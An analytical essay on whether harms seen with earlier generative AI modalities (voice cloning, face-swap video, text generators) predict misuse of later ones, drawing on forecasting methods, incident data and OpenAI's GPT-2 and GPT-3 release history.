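# Using harms observed in one modality to predict harms in the next

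## The kinds of generator and the argument from precedent

Generative AI systems learn patterns from large collections of existing material and use them to produce similar material. Since 2017, members of the public have been able to use such systems to make voices, video, still images and text, and some people have used each of these to try to hurt others. When a company is about to release a new kind of system, its staff and lawmakers often predict how it will be abused from how earlier kinds were abused, and they propose safeguards based on those predictions. This seems reasonable because fraudsters and harassers keep the same aims when a new tool appears, but it also rests on several assumptions, any of which can fail independently of the others.

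### What each kind of system does

A system's modality is the form in which it acts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses the word for the kinds of data a system takes in or puts out, including robotic actions as well as text, images and video. Outputs matter more than inputs for questions of misuse, and six are relevant: text, still images, voice, video, actions through software, and physical movement.

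A text generator writes by predicting a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. OpenAI trained its GPT-2 model solely to predict the next word from all the words before it, using 40 gigabytes of internet text (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). The method does not fix the subject or style, so one model can write a product review, a news story or a threatening letter.

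An image generator turns a written description into a picture. Many are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture that fits the description remains. These models can also repaint part of a photograph the user supplies, and Marchal, Xu and colleagues note in *Generative AI Misuse* (2024) that people who fake pictures of real individuals often rely on this function. Some older image tools did only one thing. DeepNude, for example, made fake nudes from ordinary photographs (Sophos, *$50 DeepNude app undresses women with a single click*, 2019).

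A voice generator reads text aloud, and voice cloning makes it do so in a particular person's voice, copied from a recording. Adobe's VoCo needed 20 minutes of recorded speech to do this in 2016, according to New Scientist's *Baidu can clone your voice after hearing just a minute of audio* (2018), and a service from the Canadian start-up Lyrebird needed one minute in 2017. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later research system needed three seconds.

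AI video covers two different techniques. A face-swap program puts another person's face on somebody in an existing clip, so most of the footage is real. A text-to-video model, such as OpenAI's Sora, makes the entire clip from a written description. People use the word "deepfake" for the product of either technique, or for a faked photograph or audio recording, if it shows a real person doing or saying something they did not.

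An agent carries out a multi-step task by acting through software, with little or no human oversight. Zhang and colleagues say agents can do this because they can break a goal into steps, track progress and change course when a step fails, and because they have access to files, command lines, web services and sometimes money. Suppose a fraudster wants to trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords. A text generator will write the email, but the fraudster still has to find the addresses, send the messages and use any passwords that come back. An agent with a browser and a mail account could in principle do all of this, and finish before any human reviewer stepped in.

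A robot's output is movement. What Bengio and colleagues call vision-language-action models take in camera images and a spoken or written instruction, and return motor commands. A robot adds physical force to what a misuser can do, but it also has a constraint that none of the other modalities has, because somebody must obtain the machine and it can be in only one place at a time.

### Hosted systems and open-weight models

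A developer's options for dealing with misuse depend heavily on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls, and users send it requests through a website, an app or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training and uses to compute its output. Some arrangements fall in between. For example, some companies let customers retrain a hosted model for their own purposes.

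A company that hosts its generator can change it after release, limit it from the first day, or shut it down. OpenAI previewed its image generator DALL·E to 200 artists, researchers and trusted users in the spring of 2022, then let in 1,000 people a week, and dropped the waiting list in September. During those months, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the company made its filters better at rejecting sexual and violent requests and built new ways of detecting misuse. When OpenAI opened its video generator Sora to the public, it barred most users from depicting people, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024). Sora was no longer available from 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024).

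In August 2022, Stability AI instead published the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, along with a safety classifier, a second program that removes unwanted pictures. The classifier was on by default, but the company noted in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that users could "readily" adjust the settings, and the licence made them responsible for using the model ethically and lawfully. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) wrote that one crucial difference from DALL·E was that "they released the whole thing."

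Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies or make anyone install a correction. The refusal rules, terms of service and usage logs of a hosted product do not come with the weights, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and a user with modest skill can train the safety behaviour out of a model. Developers and their partners keep some influence. Websites that distribute models can take down harmful versions, which stops many casual misusers, and developers can remove harmful examples from the data before training. Bengio and colleagues report that such filtering can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training. But a developer has to filter before anybody has seen how people misuse the model. An open-weight developer therefore relies on forecasts far more than a host, which can wait to see how people use its model and then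 adjust.

### Which modality came first

The modalities did not arrive in order of difficulty, with text first, then images, voices and video. Lyrebird opened its voice-cloning service to the public in September 2017, according to Product Hunt's *Lyrebird Beta* (2017), and a journalist who tried it described the result in The Next Web's *I trained an AI to copy my voice and it scared me silly* (2018). Face-swap video followed within two months. Anderson, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, dates the Reddit forum for it to 2 November 2017, and VICE's *Deepfakes were created as a way to own women's bodies* dates the first easy program for making the clips to mid-January 2018. The forum had almost 100,000 users by the time Reddit closed it that February, according to Hern's *Reddit bans 'deepfakes' face-swap porn community* (2018).

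Text and general-purpose image tools came later. The table below also uses Reuters' *OpenAI releases text-to-video model Sora for ChatGPT Plus and Pro users* (2024) for the launch of ChatGPT, and Futurism for the launch of ElevenLabs, a more realistic voice generator.

| Date | Modality | What the public could use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September 2017 | Voice | Lyrebird, which copied a voice from one minute of audio | Product Hunt |
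| November 2017 to January 2018 | Video | Face-swap clips on Reddit, then FakeApp for making them | Anderson; VICE |
| 14 February 2019 | Text | A small version of GPT-2, for people able to run code | OpenAI |
| June 2019 | Still image | DeepNude, which made only fake nudes | Sophos |
| 22 August 2022 | Still image | Stable Diffusion, open-weight | Willison |
| September 2022 | Still image | DALL·E, hosted, without a waiting list | OpenAI |
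| November 2022 | Text | ChatGPT, hosted | Reuters |
| 23 January 2023 | Voice | ElevenLabs, hosted | Futurism |
| 9 December 2024 | Video | Sora, hosted, for paying users | OpenAI |

Some of these dates are approximate. Sora already had rivals, so the date in its row is a late estimate for text-to-video. Text became "usable" in 2019 or 2022, depending on how much skill one expects of an ordinary person, but video comes before text either way.

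The order in which modalities arrived affects which ones can serve as precedents for others. When OpenAI warned in 2019 that people might misuse GPT-2, it cited earlier results on synthetic images, audio and video, and mentioned deepfakes by name. The inference ran from video to text, the reverse of what the tidy sequence suggests. Every modality also arrives more than once in the table. Anyone forecasting the misuse of Sora in 2024 could consult seven years of face-swap video, a precedent within the same modality and presumably a better guide than anything from text generators.

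Public access to agents and robots is harder to date. Bengio and colleagues list ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code among their examples of agents, so the public had access to some agents by the end of 2025. Their robotics examples are mostly models, which have to be connected to a machine before they can move anything, so a model's release date doesn't establish when ordinary people could use a robot.

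### Misuse and its course

Misuse means the deliberate use of an AI system to harm others. Marchal and colleagues cite automated calls that used a voice generator to imitate President Biden, in an apparent attempt to keep people in New Hampshire from voting. A system error can occur without anyone intending harm. For example, GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water because its model of the world was poor. In an accident, nobody intends harm and the system works as designed. This would be the case if a user pointed an agent at the wrong folder and the agent correctly deleted everything in it.

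The distinction matters for prediction because better models make fewer errors, such as writing about underwater fires, so a record of old errors becomes outdated. Misuse can persist because better models also produce more convincing imitations of a president, and the motive for making one remains. Precedent should therefore work better for misuse than for error, if it works at all. The distinction is not perfectly clean. Marchal and colleagues also count attacks on AI systems as misuse, while the narrower definition includes them only when the attack serves to harm someone. They also found a fair amount of political outreach and self-promotion that was misleading but not plainly malicious.

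Three further terms make it possible to compare modalities. A misuse trajectory is the course of a harm in one modality: when it began, who did it, to whom, by what means and at what scale. For example, ElevenLabs released its voice tool on 23 January 2023 and about a week later acknowledged a growing number of misuse cases. Users of the web forum 4chan had been posting clips of celebrities' cloned voices speaking racist and homophobic slurs, according to AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023). That account includes the start, the culprits, the victims and the means, but it gives no count of the clips, and scale is very often missing.

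A forecast from precedent uses harms recorded in earlier modalities to predict harms in a new one. It predicts transfer, which is the reappearance of a recorded harm in a later modality with the same purpose and similar victims. For example, the harm in the 4chan episode would have transferred if users of a new video tool made the same celebrities mouth the same slurs. Using the tool to fake damage for insurance claims would also be misuse, but people could not have forecast it from the 4chan episode.

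### The argument in four premises

Laid out in full, the case for acting on precedent before a release runs as follows.

1. Earlier harms followed a pattern that somebody could have stated in advance.
2. The causes of that pattern are present in the new modality.
3. A safeguard set before release would reduce the harm.
4. The reduction is worth its cost.

If all four premises hold, the developer should adopt the safeguard, or the lawmaker should require it. The argument needs all four, and confidence in it falls faster as premises are added than people tend to expect. Someone who gives premise 1 an 80 per cent chance, and gives premises 2 and 3 the same chance assuming the preceding ones are true, should be only about 51 per cent confident (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) that the argument has shown the safeguard would do any good. Premise 4 then depends on whether roughly even odds of a benefit justify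 a nearly certain burden, which they may well do if the burden is small and the harm is grave.

Hindsight is the main threat to premise 1. The pattern is useful only if someone could have written down beforehand who would do what to whom, specifically enough to be proved wrong. OpenAI's list of possible misuses for GPT-2 included misleading news articles, impersonation and spam, which could be checked against later events. It also allowed for applications "we can't yet anticipate", which no event could contradict. Evidence against the premise would include specific forecasts that missed the most common harm or named the wrong culprits, and signs that the pattern comes from how harms are reported. Marchal and colleagues based their study on 191 cases from the media, and they caution that it may miss covert operations and less noticeable harms.

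Premise 2 is about causes because resemblance alone is weak evidence. Most of the cases that Marchal and colleagues collected took little technical skill; people exploited tools that were easy to get and use. If ease of use drove the misuse, the same cause is present in an agent that anyone can instruct in plain English, but not in an expensive robot that only a specialist can operate. The premise would fail for any harm that depended on something the new modality lacks, such as a convincing likeness of a real person. New dangers, such as an agent that steals login details and then uses them, would show that a forecast based only on precedent is incomplete, but they would not refute the premise.

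The strongest evidence against premise 3 would be displacement, the movement of misusers from a safeguarded system to an unsafeguarded one. A fall in abuse on one company's service proves little if the same people have continued with a downloaded open-weight model. The relevant measure is total harm, and in particular marginal risk, the harm the new system adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. If the marginal risk is close to zero, a safeguard on the new system can do little to reduce total harm. A correct forecast can also lead to the wrong defence. Zhang and colleagues argue that protections built for systems that take a request and return an answer do not transfer straightforwardly to systems that act.

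The burdens in premise 4 fall largely on people who meant no harm. Bengio and colleagues observe that a model that refuses questions about cyberattacks also hinders people defending against them, that filtering training data may remove useful abilities along with dangerous ones, and that open weights let communities with few resources adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect. The "evidence dilemma", as they call it, is whether to act early on thin evidence, and perhaps do damage, or wait while the harm spreads. The dilemma is milder for a hosted system because its developer can add a safeguard later, as OpenAI did with DALL·E. Acting before release then prevents only the harm that would have occurred in the meantime, and premise 4 fails if that period is short and the harm in it slight. A developer that releases open weights has no comparable opportunity later, so the same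 precedent can justify much more caution.

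## How to tell whether one modality predicted another

Premise 1 is that earlier harms followed a pattern somebody could have stated in advance. This is a claim about forecasts, and researchers have well-tested ways of checking forecasts. Most of these methods come from fields with far more data. A forecaster of road-building costs can consult well over a hundred finished roads, while anyone forecasting the misuse of video generators in 2024 had only a handful of earlier generators to study, mostly through news reports.

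### Forecasts that can fail

The forecast "it will be used for fraud" will come true for almost any new communication tool, because millions of people may use the tool and only one of them has to commit fraud. Someone who had never heard of voice cloning could have made the same forecast about video just as confidently, so its success is very weak evidence that voice predicted video.

We can measure this weakness with Bayes' rule. Suppose fraud with a new tool has a 99 per cent chance of occurring if precedent is a good guide to misuse, and a 98 per cent chance if it is a poor guide. If the fraud occurs, the odds that precedent is a good guide rise by about 1 per cent (0.99/0.98 ≈ 1.01). A riskier forecast might have a 60 per cent chance of coming true if precedent is a good guide and a 20 per cent chance if it is a poor one, so its success would triple the odds.

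Forecasters can take more risk by committing to several claims. The table splits a hypothetical forecast about video, based on voice cloning, into six parts that someone could check separately.

| Part | Forecast | Outcome that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | Payment fraud by impersonation is the commonest misuse | Sexual or political misuse is commoner |
| Offender | Organised criminals | People who know the victim |
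| Victim | Finance staff at large companies | Private individuals |
| Channel | Live video calls | Recorded clips in advertisements |
| Timing | First case within a year of public access | No case until the third year |
| Size | Larger losses than from cloned voices in the same year | Smaller losses |

The parts of a forecast matter because safeguards depend on them. A developer who foresees the fraud but expects it on live calls might restrict real-time generation, which would not stop fake advertisements. The timing of the harm affects whether a safeguard has to be ready on release day, and its size affects whether the safeguard is worth building. Anyone who fills in all six rows will probably get at least one wrong, so marking each row separately is fairer than passing or failing the whole forecast.

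### Choosing the past cases

A forecaster also needs a sensible starting probability. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information that could supply one. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as the author, style and plot of a new novel. Distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out, such as the usual sales of novels. For a new video generator, the singular information includes its realism, price and filters, and the distributional information is what people did with earlier generators. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable.

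Kahneman and Tversky suggested a five-step remedy, which they acknowledged nobody had evaluated systematically. The forecaster picks a reference class of past cases, estimates the spread of outcomes in it, makes an intuitive guess about the new case, judges how predictable such cases are, and moves the guess towards the class average. The less predictable the outcome, the further the guess should move. For example, suppose earlier generators led to an average of 10 reported frauds in their first year, and an expert who has tried the new one expects 50. If such experts' guesses have been only moderately reliable, an estimate of around 30 is more sensible.

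Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, described the first practical use of the idea, for British transport projects. His reference class for roads had 172 completed projects, and 80 per cent of them overran their estimated cost by 32 per cent or less. A planner with an estimate of £100 million who will accept a one-in-five risk of overspending should therefore budget £132 million, and can do so without foreseeing which strike or design change will cause an overrun.

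No such reference class exists for the misuse of AI. Flyvbjerg conceded that a class is harder to choose for unfamiliar technologies, and that a forecast based on precedent may miss outcomes more extreme than any on record. Even with plenty of data, choosing a class means trading size against similarity. For text-to-video, "all communication technologies" would be a large class, but it would include telegrams and chatbots, which have little in common. "Earlier video generators" would be a much closer match, but that class has about one member, face-swapping. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, found the same difficulty throughout the 61 articles they reviewed. In one study of 52 projects, matching on more properties made the forecasts more accurate but shrank the classes and made the results less reliable.

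Two techniques from this literature help a little. The first is to compare cases that share relevant traits, even if they differ in type. Cantarelli and colleagues report that researchers estimating the cost of fusion power plants, which nobody has yet built, used other projects of similar novelty and complexity. An analyst of misuse could likewise group tools by what makes them easy to abuse rather than by whether they produce sound or pictures. The second technique is to compare a different quantity. Kahneman and Tversky noted that development projects in different industries are easier to compare by percentage overrun than by cost. Similarly, the number of months between public access and the first reported fraud is easier to compare across modalities than the number of frauds.

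Reference-class forecasting has a good overall but mixed record. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, in which the method would have prevented some loss-making dams but also some worthwhile ones, and would not have improved the economic performance of the group as a whole. A developer who restricts every product that resembles a misused one runs the same risk.

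### Structured analogies

When there are too few cases for statistics, a forecaster can still compare them methodically. *Structured analogies in forecasting* (Green, 2004) describes a procedure in which experts list as many analogies as they can, rate how similar each one is to the target, and match each analogy's outcome to a possible outcome of the target. An administrator, rather than the experts, then turns these answers into a forecast. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, administrators usually give more weight to more similar cases.

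The main test is Green and Armstrong's *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), which compared structured analogies with experts' unaided judgment for predicting the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 per cent of the time, or 60 per cent when the experts could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Letting experts collaborate didn't help.

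The method therefore beat guesswork but was still wrong more often than right. The 60 per cent figure is encouraging, but those experts may have been better forecasters anyway, since their experience wasn't randomly assigned. *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) later found a smaller benefit, with structured analogies improving accuracy by an average of 8.4 per cent over unaided judgment. Misuse is probably harder to predict than the conflicts were, because Green and Armstrong's experts could match their analogies to a set of possible decisions, while a forecaster of misuse also has to think of the possibilities.

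If the results carry over at all, a company preparing to release a video generator should consult people who dealt firsthand with abuse of voice cloning or face-swaps, and ask each of them separately for more than one precedent.

### Warnings remembered and forgotten

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was once you know what happened. It affects which precedent people choose as well as how they remember forecasts. After a wave of fraud on video calls, cloned voices on the telephone look like the obvious forerunner. If the wave had been fake evidence in court, doctored photographs would have seemed the obvious forerunner instead. Both precedents were available beforehand, and a forecaster would have had to say which one mattered.

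Selective recall makes the problem worse. Suppose commentators publish 40 specific warnings before a release and 6 come true. People cite those 6 in later articles and in testimony to lawmakers, often with the dates of the original warnings, and hardly anybody looks up the other 34. The commentators seem prescient, although only 15 per cent of their warnings came true.

A fair test would start from a fixed set of documents dated before the release, such as company announcements and official threat assessments, and include every forecast in them. The testers would decide what counts as success before looking at the outcomes. They would also count harms that became common but that nobody had predicted, which a list of warnings leaves out.

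Even this test can mislead when people heed a warning. OpenAI barred most users from depicting people when it released Sora, so finding few fake celebrity videos made with Sora would not show that a forecast of them was wrong. The forecaster can avoid this problem by stating a condition, such as "if the company releases the tool without restrictions on real people". If the company then adds such restrictions, the forecast is not scored and doesn't count as evidence for or against precedent.

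### Scoring three forecasts

Forecasts with probabilities are easier to judge, because scoring can then penalise a confident mistake more than a hesitant one. A common measure is the Brier score, which *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) defines as the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25.

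The probabilities and outcomes in this example are invented. In early 2024, one forecaster studies the misuse of voice cloning and makes three forecasts about video for the end of 2025. A rival ignores voice cloning, agrees that fraud is nearly certain, and gives each of the other two outcomes a 50 per cent chance.

| Forecast for video | From precedent | Rival | Assumed outcome | Squared error, precedent | Squared error, rival |
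|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody will use it for fraud | 0.99 | 0.99 | Yes (1) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Most known fraud victims will be private individuals | 0.60 | 0.50 | Yes (1) | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Losses in 2025 will exceed those from cloned voices | 0.70 | 0.50 | No (0) | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| **Brier score (mean)** | | | | **0.217** | **0.167** |

The first forecaster's score of 0.217 beats the 0.25 earned by answering 50 per cent throughout, but only because of the near-certain forecast about fraud. Without that forecast the score is 0.325, which is worse than 0.25. The rival also scored better than the first forecaster, so in this example knowledge of voice cloning made the forecasts worse overall. It helped a little with the victims but misled the forecaster about the losses.

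Three forecasts are far too few to rank anybody, and a different outcome in the last row would have reversed the result. The comparison with the rival is still the right one for premise 1, because it tests whether precedent improved on what a sensible person would have said without it.

### What three successes can prove

The number of modalities is a tighter limit than the number of forecasts. Voice, video, text and still images are four modalities, so there are three transitions from one to the next. If a harm transferred at all three, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that it will transfer again.

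The rule assumes that the harm transfers with the same unknown probability *p* at each transition, and that before any evidence, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* transitions, the chance of another success is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is 1/2 with no evidence and 4/5 after three successes in three transitions. The 4/5 is the probability of four successes in a row divided by the probability of three. For a given *p*, these probabilities are *p*⁴ and *p*³, which average 1/5 and 1/4 over all values of *p*.

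This calculation treats the transitions as independent, which they may not be. For example, a burst of press interest in generative AI could have brought the misuse of text, images and voices to light at about the same time. The three successes would then share one cause and count as a single observation, and the rule would give (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 2/3. The chance that *p* is below one half, meaning that the harm usually fails to transfer, would rise from 1 in 16 with three independent successes to 1 in 4 with one.

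The true figure for most harms is presumably somewhere between these two. Neither is a very reliable estimate, because the starting assumption is wrong for a harm like fraud, which everybody expected from the start. The rule also assumes that the next transition is like the earlier ones, but a move from video to robots may be very different from a move from voice to video. Still, the arithmetic limits how much confidence the pattern alone can justify. Anyone who claims 95 per cent confidence from three successes must be relying on something else, most likely a view about causes.

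### What the counts measure

Counting successful predictions requires knowing what harms occurred, and the available data are poor. Bengio and colleagues consider the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery well documented, but say there is limited systematic data on its prevalence and severity.

The number of reports is the product of three quantities: how much people use a tool, how often a use does harm, and what share of the harms people report. Suppose reports rise from 10 to 60 in a year. If use tripled and journalists became twice as likely to cover each case, the tool is no more dangerous per use than before, although total harm has tripled. If use and coverage instead stayed the same, each use has become six times as dangerous.

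Counts in incident databases, which are public catalogues of reported harms, depend on news coverage, and hotline counts of AI-generated abuse imagery depend on how hard analysts search for it. Neither source adjusts for how much each modality is used. Comparing modalities by these counts therefore risks measuring journalists' interest in each one instead of its rate of harm.

Such sources are also better at confirming forecasts than at refuting them. One well-documented case proves that a harm occurred, but finding no cases may mean that nobody noticed or reported the harm. Dropping the unresolved forecasts will therefore overstate how well precedent predicts harms, and counting them all as failures will understate it.

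### Deepfakes treated as an epidemic

Epidemiologists have similar trouble with disease, since case numbers arrive late and rise when more people take tests. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses their methods and defines six phases for a type of harm. In the first, nobody has recorded a case. The harm may then be rare, expand rapidly, or become endemic, persisting at a steady level with or without effective countermeasures. In the last phase, it is rare because the countermeasures work.

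The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection that held 1,200 incidents on 13 October 2025. The method corrects the monthly counts for reporting delays, amount of use, and media attention. It then uses statistical routines to check the corrected counts for lasting shifts.

For deepfakes, the team had 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so as a proxy for exposure, the opportunity for harm to occur, the team used stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can star projects. It added up the stars of eight deepfake programs, halving the weight of old stars every 24 months. For media attention, it used the volume of Google searches for "deepfake". A regression on these figures and a time trend gave an expected number of incidents for each month, and the team treated any excess as a sign of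 increased risk.

The raw count stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023, but the adjusted series rose in March 2022 and stayed higher for the 43 months to the end of the data. Abraham and colleagues conclude that deepfake harm went from dormant to endemic without a distinct outbreak, and that no countermeasure has reversed the change.

The broad pattern of a low period followed by a high one held when the team varied its assumptions, but the date of the break changed. One check moved it to September 2021, and a finer division of the series put the main jump in January 2023. Abraham and colleagues associate the March 2022 break with the face-swap programs Roop and FaceFusion, but a date that can shift by 16 months is weak evidence about which tools were responsible.

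GitHub stars are also a weak measure of use. They reflect programmers' interest in open-source software, so they miss customers of hosted voice-cloning services and may count people who never run the programs they star. From February to September 2025, the database gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate on record, yet estimated risk in the finer analysis was close to its long-run average because the number of stars had also grown. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less dangerous or stars had simply grown faster than incidents.

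The early data are also very sparse. According to the paper, risk fell significantly between the three months before TikTok changed its deepfake policy in August 2020 and the three months after. But the database gained only about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month in that period, or roughly one every three months, so a case or two could have produced the result. Three standard models, given the same history, projected 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year. Since forecasts differ sixfold even for the same kind of harm, there is little reason to expect precise forecasts of size when the modality changes.

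Abraham and colleagues judged incident data insufficient on its own, mainly because of a test on self-driving cars. California requires companies that test such cars to report every collision within ten days and to disclose the miles driven each year. The team compared these independent records with the incident database for January 2019 to February 2025. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.123, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and allowing for late reports made little difference. When the team assigned phases from each source separately, the two agreed in 15.3 per cent of months, against 9.7 per cent expected by chance. Collisions involving Cruise fell from between six and eight a month to almost none after it suspended operations in October 2023, but the database did not reflect the drop.

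The team's solution is to have a panel of experts interpret the data using what they know about how companies deploy the technology. To demonstrate this, the team interpreted the car incidents itself and identified the arrival of Waymo and Cruise in California and Cruise's departure. The interpretation is plausible, but the team made it years after the events, when hindsight could easily have helped.

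No regulator collects reports on deepfakes the way California collects collision reports, but news-based records can show which types of harm occurred, roughly when the first known case appeared, and often the channel and the victim. They identify offenders less reliably, since many are anonymous, and they cannot show whether a forecast of the amount of harm was right. The best available test of premise 1 is therefore a forecast from precedent that names the victim and the channel, because existing records can show if it was wrong.

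## Text generators: the misuse expected and the misuse observed

Misuse of text generators is better documented than misuse in any other modality. OpenAI published the misuses it expected in 2019, admitted in 2022 that some of its concerns had been misplaced, and has published regular reports on the users it bans since February 2024. Many of its forecasts were based on precedent, usually what people had already done without AI. Propagandists had long paid people to write misleading articles and posts, so a machine that could write them for almost nothing seemed likely to attract propagandists first.

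### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but first released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company worried about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. Larger versions tend to write coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI released them one at a time and did research in between. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to have time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

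| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 | Months in public use before the last release |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – | 9 |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | 6 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | 3 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0 |

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, OpenAI's partners at Cornell University, obtained the scores by asking people to rate machine-written news stories for clarity, accuracy and believability. Many readers who noticed errors explained them away because the story seemed plausible. OpenAI wrote that it was more inclined to release the fourth version because it scored only 0.19 points higher than the third.

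This argument from marginal risk is sound within limits, since anyone could already download a model that was nearly as convincing. But the gain was small partly because OpenAI had released the third version three months earlier, and the gain over the second version was 0.84 points. A developer who compares each model only with its predecessor can release a dangerous model through a series of small steps.

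Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They collected white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing and trained a separate copy of the model on each set. They then looked for words distinctive of each copy's output and checked how well a program could sort the output by ideology. The copies learned their ideologies fairly quickly and could produce consistent propaganda. This showed that extremists could misuse the model, but it did not show whether any of them wanted to.

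OpenAI also built a detector that could tell the largest model's writing from human writing about 95 per cent of the time. The detector is less useful than this figure suggests, because the test used equal numbers of human and machine samples, and real websites may have far more of one than the other. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written, and the detector is wrong about 5 per cent of each kind. It will catch 95 of the 100 but also flag 495 posts by people, so about five in six of the posts it flags will be human-written. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working detector would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate. The detector was also less accurate on short texts, and passed 90 per cent only at around 70 words.

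### What nine months could show

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far." Its staff had been watching forums where people organise hate and disinformation campaigns. According to Solaiman and colleagues, the staff found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords), but no code or documentation for doing it. The talk had declined by mid-May, and those involved showed little technical understanding.

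This is little evidence about the full model, which the public had not yet used. The closest version had been available for only three months, and it was still hard to get convincing messages from GPT-2 without a person checking them, which would have removed much of what a spammer could save by using it.

The monitoring was also poorly suited to finding the most likely offenders. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential misusers into amateurs, moderately skilled programmers, and well-resourced groups, such as state-sponsored ones. They thought the well-resourced groups were the most likely to misuse GPT-2, but such groups rarely discuss their plans on public forums, and OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to fighting them.

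Finding no misuse of the smaller versions on the forums is only weak evidence that the full model was harmless. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the forums had a 20 per cent chance of revealing such misuse within nine months if the full model was dangerous, and a 5 per cent chance if it was harmless. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds of danger by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. Someone who began at even odds should still put the chance of danger at about 46 per cent.

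A longer delay might not have helped much. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so capable people didn't need to wait for OpenAI to release it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that substantial research on a system's social effects sometimes takes years, and that the weights of Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its first hosted release. Choosing from a wider range of testers would probably have been an easier improvement. OpenAI negotiated access with four partner institutions itself, whereas *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommends letting a neutral third party decide who gets early access, partly so that auditors don't fear losing access if they publish unflattering results.

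The nine months produced one good forecast. Solaiman and colleagues reasoned that unskilled people would become a threat once somebody built an easy interface for generating text in bulk, and they cited a deepfake app and a tool for flooding websites with traffic as precedents. They could not say when someone would build one, but OpenAI itself did so seven months later.

### GPT-3 and the limit on length

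In June 2020, OpenAI began giving selected developers access to its next model, GPT-3. Because it hosted the model, it could see what customers were doing instead of searching forums for hints. OpenAI said in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, and that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most." It had prepared for misleading political content and for malware written with Codex, its code generator. It had given less weight to cases such as spam for dubious medical products and users role-playing racist fantasies.

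OpenAI had named spam as a risk in 2019, so its error was partly one of emphasis. The company admitted that it had foreseen some misuses but not how common they would be. Racist role-play is harder to classify, because a user who writes such a story in private may break OpenAI's rules without harming anybody else, and so not commit misuse in the strict sense. OpenAI gave no breakdown of the cases, so outsiders cannot tell whether propaganda was rare on GPT-3 or merely outnumbered.

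OpenAI had aimed its rules and detection systems at the misuses it expected, so it had no clear policy on some others and took longer to deal with them.

OpenAI had also based a safeguard on precedent. In earlier influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion), people had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI treated long text as the danger and limited the length of GPT-3's output. After a pilot study of longer output, it concluded that the limits had little effect on policy violations. It came to believe that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, could be the greater risk.

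The pilot is weak evidence because OpenAI tested long text with a small number of customers, who may have been better behaved than the general public. A count of violations also doesn't measure how many people read the results. Still, the limit's failure is easy to explain, since neither spam nor racist role-play needs much length and anyone who wants a long article can request it in pieces. OpenAI was right that propagandists would want the tool, but the limit could work only if they also kept writing long articles and had no easy way around it.

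### The forecast of 2023

In January 2023, researchers from Georgetown University, the Stanford Internet Observatory and OpenAI released *Forecasting Potential Misuses of Language Models for Disinformation Campaigns*, which grew out of a workshop. They expected cheaper text to attract new propagandists and to favour firms that run campaigns for hire. Campaigns would become easier to expand, and could include personalised messages and chatbots that converse in real time. The text could be more persuasive, especially when propagandists knew the local language poorly, and harder to detect because they wouldn't need to paste the same message repeatedly.

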